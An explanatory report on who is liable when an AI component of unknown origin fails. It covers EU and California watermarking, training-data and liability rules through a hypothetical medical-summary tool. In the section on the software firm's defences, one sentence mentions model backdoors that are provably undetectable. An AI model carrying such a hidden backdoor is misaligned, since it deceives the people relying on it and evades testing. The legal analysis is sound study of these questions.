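According to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*, systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, and the rules don't cover content made before August. Several years of unmarked text will therefore stay on the web, where crawlers can collect it. By early December, Anthropic listed text watermarks for models released long before the deadline.

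In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how companies can comply with the mandatory duties in Article 50. Anthropic counts about 190 signatories. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), the Code also encourages metadata that records the AI system, its provider and the time of generation.

If the software firm sells WardNote in the EU, it is probably the provider of a system that generates text, even though it never trained a model. Since Tern-Med-Q4 comes without a watermark, the firm would have to add one. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the deployers' duty. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this exemption could cover many of those who post deepfakes.

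The Act's marking rules don't require social media platforms to keep the marks. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one optional way to do so.

### California's phased duties

California gives platforms a more direct duty. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, was due to take effect in January 2026, but a second law, AB 853, postponed it to 2 August and extended it. The Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it wouldn't apply to WardNote's summaries. The duties arrive in stages:

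| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly users | Put a hidden disclosure in generated content, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data and show it to users, and do not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites that host generative AI systems for download | Do not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required disclosures |
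| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Let users include a record of origin, and switch it on by default where feasible |

Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that the first stage of California's AI disclosure rules took effect on schedule. Violations can cost $5,000 each, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*.

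According to National Law Review, the rule for hosting sites covers any site that offers Californians a generative system's source code or weights, which includes model hubs. A hub could check whether an image generator's standard software adds a mark, but it could hardly stop a user from removing that step after downloading the software.

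## Who answers when the origin of a component is unknown

Suppose Tern sometimes drops the decimal point when it copies a number. Tern-Med and Tern-Med-Q4 inherit the fault, and in January 2027 WardNote turns a dose of 2.5 mg into 25 mg in its summary of a letter. A doctor relies on the summary, and the overdose injures the patient. The hospital may be liable for the doctor's mistake under national medical negligence law. The patient may also have a claim against the makers of the software, though neither the patient nor the hospital has heard of most of them.

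### The claim against the software firm

In the EU, the patient's best claim is probably against the firm that sells WardNote. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states had until that date to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products. Under the new directive, software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Its manufacturer is liable without fault, so the patient has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the firm was careless.

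The firm is also liable for defective components that it built into WardNote, even free ones. If a hobbyist gives a model away outside any business and a firm builds it into a commercial product, the injured person can claim from the firm but not from the hobbyist. The firm may agree with its suppliers on who bears the cost, but no contract can exclude its liability to the injured person (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

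The firm can't defend itself by saying that it didn't know where Tern-Med-Q4 came from. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that even the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. Ordinary testing would reveal a dropped decimal point. The firm would have a better argument if the fault were a backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable, although member states may remove this defence for some products. A third party's actions, including an attacker's, do not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product.

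The patient can't inspect how WardNote works, so the directive makes the case easier to prove. Once the patient has made a plausible claim, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the firm does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of such complexity. The firm can rebut any of these presumptions.

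These rules help less when a record never existed. The firm can't disclose a training log that the university didn't keep, so the missing log doesn't by itself create a presumption of defect. The lack of a presumption hardly affects the claim against the firm, because the wrong dose in the summary is strong evidence on its own. It matters much more in a claim against somebody further up the chain.

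### Tracing the fault to an earlier maker

The patient can sue the maker of a defective component as well as the firm. If the firm pays compensation, it can try to recover the money from others who are liable. The patient and the firm would both need to know where the fault began. An expert could investigate by giving all three models the same letters. If Tern drops the decimal point, the fault was there from the start. If only Tern-Med and Tern-Med-Q4 drop it, fine-tuning probably caused the fault, and if only Tern-Med-Q4 does, quantising probably did.

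This test requires the exact version of each model, and the hub's base-model field doesn't record versions. If the company has since replaced Tern's files, it can argue that the expert tested a different version from the one the university used.

The company is liable as a component manufacturer if it supplied Tern in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside such activity. This exclusion is harder to apply to a company that gives its weights away to attract customers to a paid service. The company can also defend itself by proving that the fault probably did not exist when it released Tern, or that WardNote's design caused the fault.

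The university counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modified Tern and then supplied the result commercially. Adapting a general-purpose model to medical letters could well qualify, since it changes the model's purpose and the harm a mistake can do. Someone who modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part they did not affect. This defence is harder to use for a fine-tuned model than for a refurbished machine, because fine-tuning can change every weight. But if the university published Tern-Med free of charge as research, the directive probably does not apply to it.

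The non-profit behind Commonpage is an even less likely defendant. The European Parliament and Council say that information is not a product, which probably excludes a dataset of web text. Someone suing for negligence under national law would have to show that Tern learned the fault from particular pages and that the non-profit should have prevented it.

A distributor becomes liable if nobody can identify a responsible business in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. The same rule covers some online marketplaces that consumers could mistake for the seller. A hub that offers free downloads to developers doesn't fit either description well, but a cloud platform that sells access to models from a catalogue looks more like a distributor.

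| Possible defendant | What the claim would have to show | Missing record that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | WardNote gave the wrong dose and this caused the injury | The summary and the version of WardNote that produced it |
| Hobbyist | Quantising introduced the fault, and the upload was commercial or negligent | The name behind "nightheron"; the hash of the model before quantising |
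| University | Fine-tuning introduced the fault, and the release was commercial or negligent | The fine-tuning log and the version of Tern used |
| Company | Tern had the fault when the company released it | A copy or hash of the original release |
| Non-profit | Its pages caused the fault, through its negligence | The list of Tern's training data |
| Hub | It acted as a distributor and could not name its supplier | The uploader's identity |

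In most rows, the missing record weakens the claim. But it could create a claim against the hub, since a distributor can avoid liability by naming its supplier, and a hub without the record may be unable to do so.

The patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable business. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, even if nobody has identified the maker by then. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

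Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm. It doesn't cover the hospital's financial losses. If a malicious package had leaked the patient's letter instead, the patient would have to rely on data protection law.

### What the AI Act makes each maker hand over

The EU's AI Act requires some of the records needed for these claims. Public authorities enforce the Act, and a breach doesn't automatically entitle the patient to compensation. But under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered.

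Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts another system to a high-risk use takes over the provider's duties. High-risk systems can include AI in medical devices. If the firm sold WardNote only for filing letters and the hospital began using it to set doses, the hospital could become the provider.

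When another party becomes the provider of an AI system, the original provider must give it technical documentation, disclose known limitations and allow it access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its models, tools or components. The agreement must set out the information and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. If Tern-Med-Q4 still counts as a general-purpose model, the firm would apparently need a written agreement with a hobbyist it knows only as "nightheron". For exempt components, Recital 89 only encourages documentation such as model cards and datasheets.

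These duties take effect too late to help the patient. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as employment and education to 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), systems already in service by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly. A version of WardNote sold in 2027 might therefore never have to comply.

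### The training-data summary

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what Article 53 requires of providers:

- technical documentation that authorities can request;
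- documentation for firms that build the model into their products, including the origin of its training data;
- a policy for complying with copyright law;
- a public, "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content.

Open-source providers are exempt from the first two obligations unless their model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk. If the company published Tern under a fully open licence, it would not have to write the document that would help the software firm most. A licence that bans commercial use or charges very large users an extra fee does not count as open, so the company would lose the exemption if it used one.

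Open-source providers must still provide the copyright policy and the public summary because an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data, as the European Commission (2025) explains. For this reason, the consultancy inno3, in *Open Source and AI*, calls the exclusion of open systems "largely formal". That understates the exclusion's effect on the software firm, which needs more than a public summary. A summary might show that Tern's training data included Commonpage, but it wouldn't identify the pages that caused Tern to misread a dose.

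### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify how much someone must change a general-purpose model before they have to provide these documents. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

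The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of weights unchanged, so the test comes down to

data used in fine-tuning / data used in original training > 1/3.

Suppose the company trained Tern on 10 trillion tokens, and the university made three passes over 20 million tokens of hospital letters. The university's share is 60 million / 10 trillion, or 0.0006%. It would need more than 3.3 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so it doesn't have to publish a summary of the letters. It could still count as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, where the test is how the modification changed the product's purpose and risks, not how much computing power it used.

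Cursor's Composer 2 would be above the threshold. By Cursor's account, its own training used about three times as much computing power as the training of the base model, Kimi, or about nine times the threshold. If Cursor offered the model in the EU, it would have to provide a summary of only the data it added. Kimi's provider would be responsible for the rest.

A missing record can also turn a modifier into a provider. The threshold is normally a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the European Commission uses a third of 10²³ operations instead for most models. If training Tern took 6 × 10²³ operations, the threshold would normally be 2 × 10²³, but for a modifier who couldn't estimate Tern's figure it would be about 3.3 × 10²², a sixth as high.

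The original developer can pass on responsibility more directly by releasing Tern only outside the EU and clearly excluding the EU market. A firm that then built Tern into a product sold in the EU would become Tern's provider and would have to summarise training data it may never have seen. The hub isn't the provider of a model that somebody else developed and uploaded.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

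The AI Act's documents describe how makers built a model. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers the security of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, has had to send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Mayer Brown's account of the omnibus mentions no change to this law.

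Tern's dropped decimal point would not trigger a report, because it didn't result from an attack. A malicious package in WardNote might, if the Act covers WardNote. The Act excludes products already covered by the EU's regulation on medical devices.

Most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to keep a bill of materials, but it only has to list a product's top-level dependencies. WardNote's could therefore list Tern-Med-Q4 and omit Tern.

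### California's AB 2013

AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information. The law applies to systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022.

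The California law applies further down the chain than the Commission's test because it has no computing threshold. Fine-tuning counts if it materially changes what a system does or how well it does it. The university might therefore have to describe the hospital letters in California but not in the EU. However, the law covers only systems for "members of the public", which excludes a hospital's medical staff. If only doctors use WardNote, the firm may not have to provide a summary for it.

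### When a licence does not give permission

A copyright owner could also claim that the software firm never had permission to use a component. Copyright law generally forbids copying without permission, and even a permissive licence gives permission only on conditions. Jewitt and colleagues found that few of the models they audited included the required licence text and copyright notice. They argue that reuse without these may fall outside the licence and so count as unauthorised copying.

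A US appeals court accepted the main step of this argument in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). A company had used files from a free model-railway program without the author's name and copyright notice, which the licence required it to keep. The court ruled that these terms were conditions of the permission to copy, so breaking them could infringe copyright as well as breach a contract.

The case is less helpful to a publisher who labelled a model "MIT" but left out the licence text. That publisher would have trouble suing users for not keeping a notice it never supplied, and a court might treat the label itself as permission. A label from someone who didn't own the rights is a greater danger. If Tern's licence forbids medical use and the university labels Tern-Med as MIT, the hobbyist and the firm still don't get permission for medical use, because the university had no right to grant it. It's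 also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights at all, since a training program produces them automatically.

The law on training is even less certain. In the US, developers often rely on fair use, which permits some copying without a licence, but judges decide it case by case. Jewitt and colleagues cite two 2025 rulings with opposite outcomes. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge allowed Meta's use of books to train language models, largely because the authors who sued had not shown that this use harmed the market for their work. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the judge ruled against a company that had copied a legal publisher's case summaries to build a competing research tool.

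Both outcomes depended on what the developer copied and how the result affected the original's market. A developer with no list of its training data would struggle to argue either point. In the EU, rights holders can reserve their works from text and data mining, and the AI Act requires a copyright policy that respects these reservations. If Commonpage's crawler didn't save each site's terms, the non-profit may be unable to show which pages were reserved on the day it copied them.

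### Whether hubs should require provenance

A hub could collect many of these missing records by refusing models that lack them. A publisher can name a model's parent far more easily on the day of release than an investigator can identify it years later. The current rules also leave the firm liable for free components while exempting many of the people who know how they were made. The European Commission places the duties on the uploader, but authorities can't easily enforce them against an anonymous account in another country.

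Small publishers would bear much of the burden. A large company can assign staff to documentation, while a hobbyist might stop publishing or move to a site without the rule. A compulsory field also doesn't guarantee a true answer, because people in a hurry may enter anything that gets them past the form. An entry that names the wrong parent model can mislead an investigator more than a blank one, and a hub can't check most entries without running ancestry tests on every model.

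Privacy and trade secrets are reasons to limit what a hub publishes, but not necessarily what it records. The hobbyist may have good reasons to use a pseudonym, and a detailed description of the hospital letters could reveal whose patients they concern. The hub could record the hobbyist's identity and disclose it only under a court order, though thieves could steal the record. Companies could keep their training records themselves and publish only hashes of them. The Product Liability Directive already lets courts protect trade secrets in evidence.

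The work involved depends on how much a hub demands. It could require each publisher of a derived model to give the parent's name and exact version, or to state that they don't know. This would take a few minutes, and a firm would see the "unknown" before it built a product on the model. Verified identities and full training records take much more work, so a hub might require them only for the most widely used models. Wang and colleagues found licence conflicts in two models with more than 107 million and 5 million downloads. Correcting the records of models like these would help far more people than tracing the origin of every abandoned upload.
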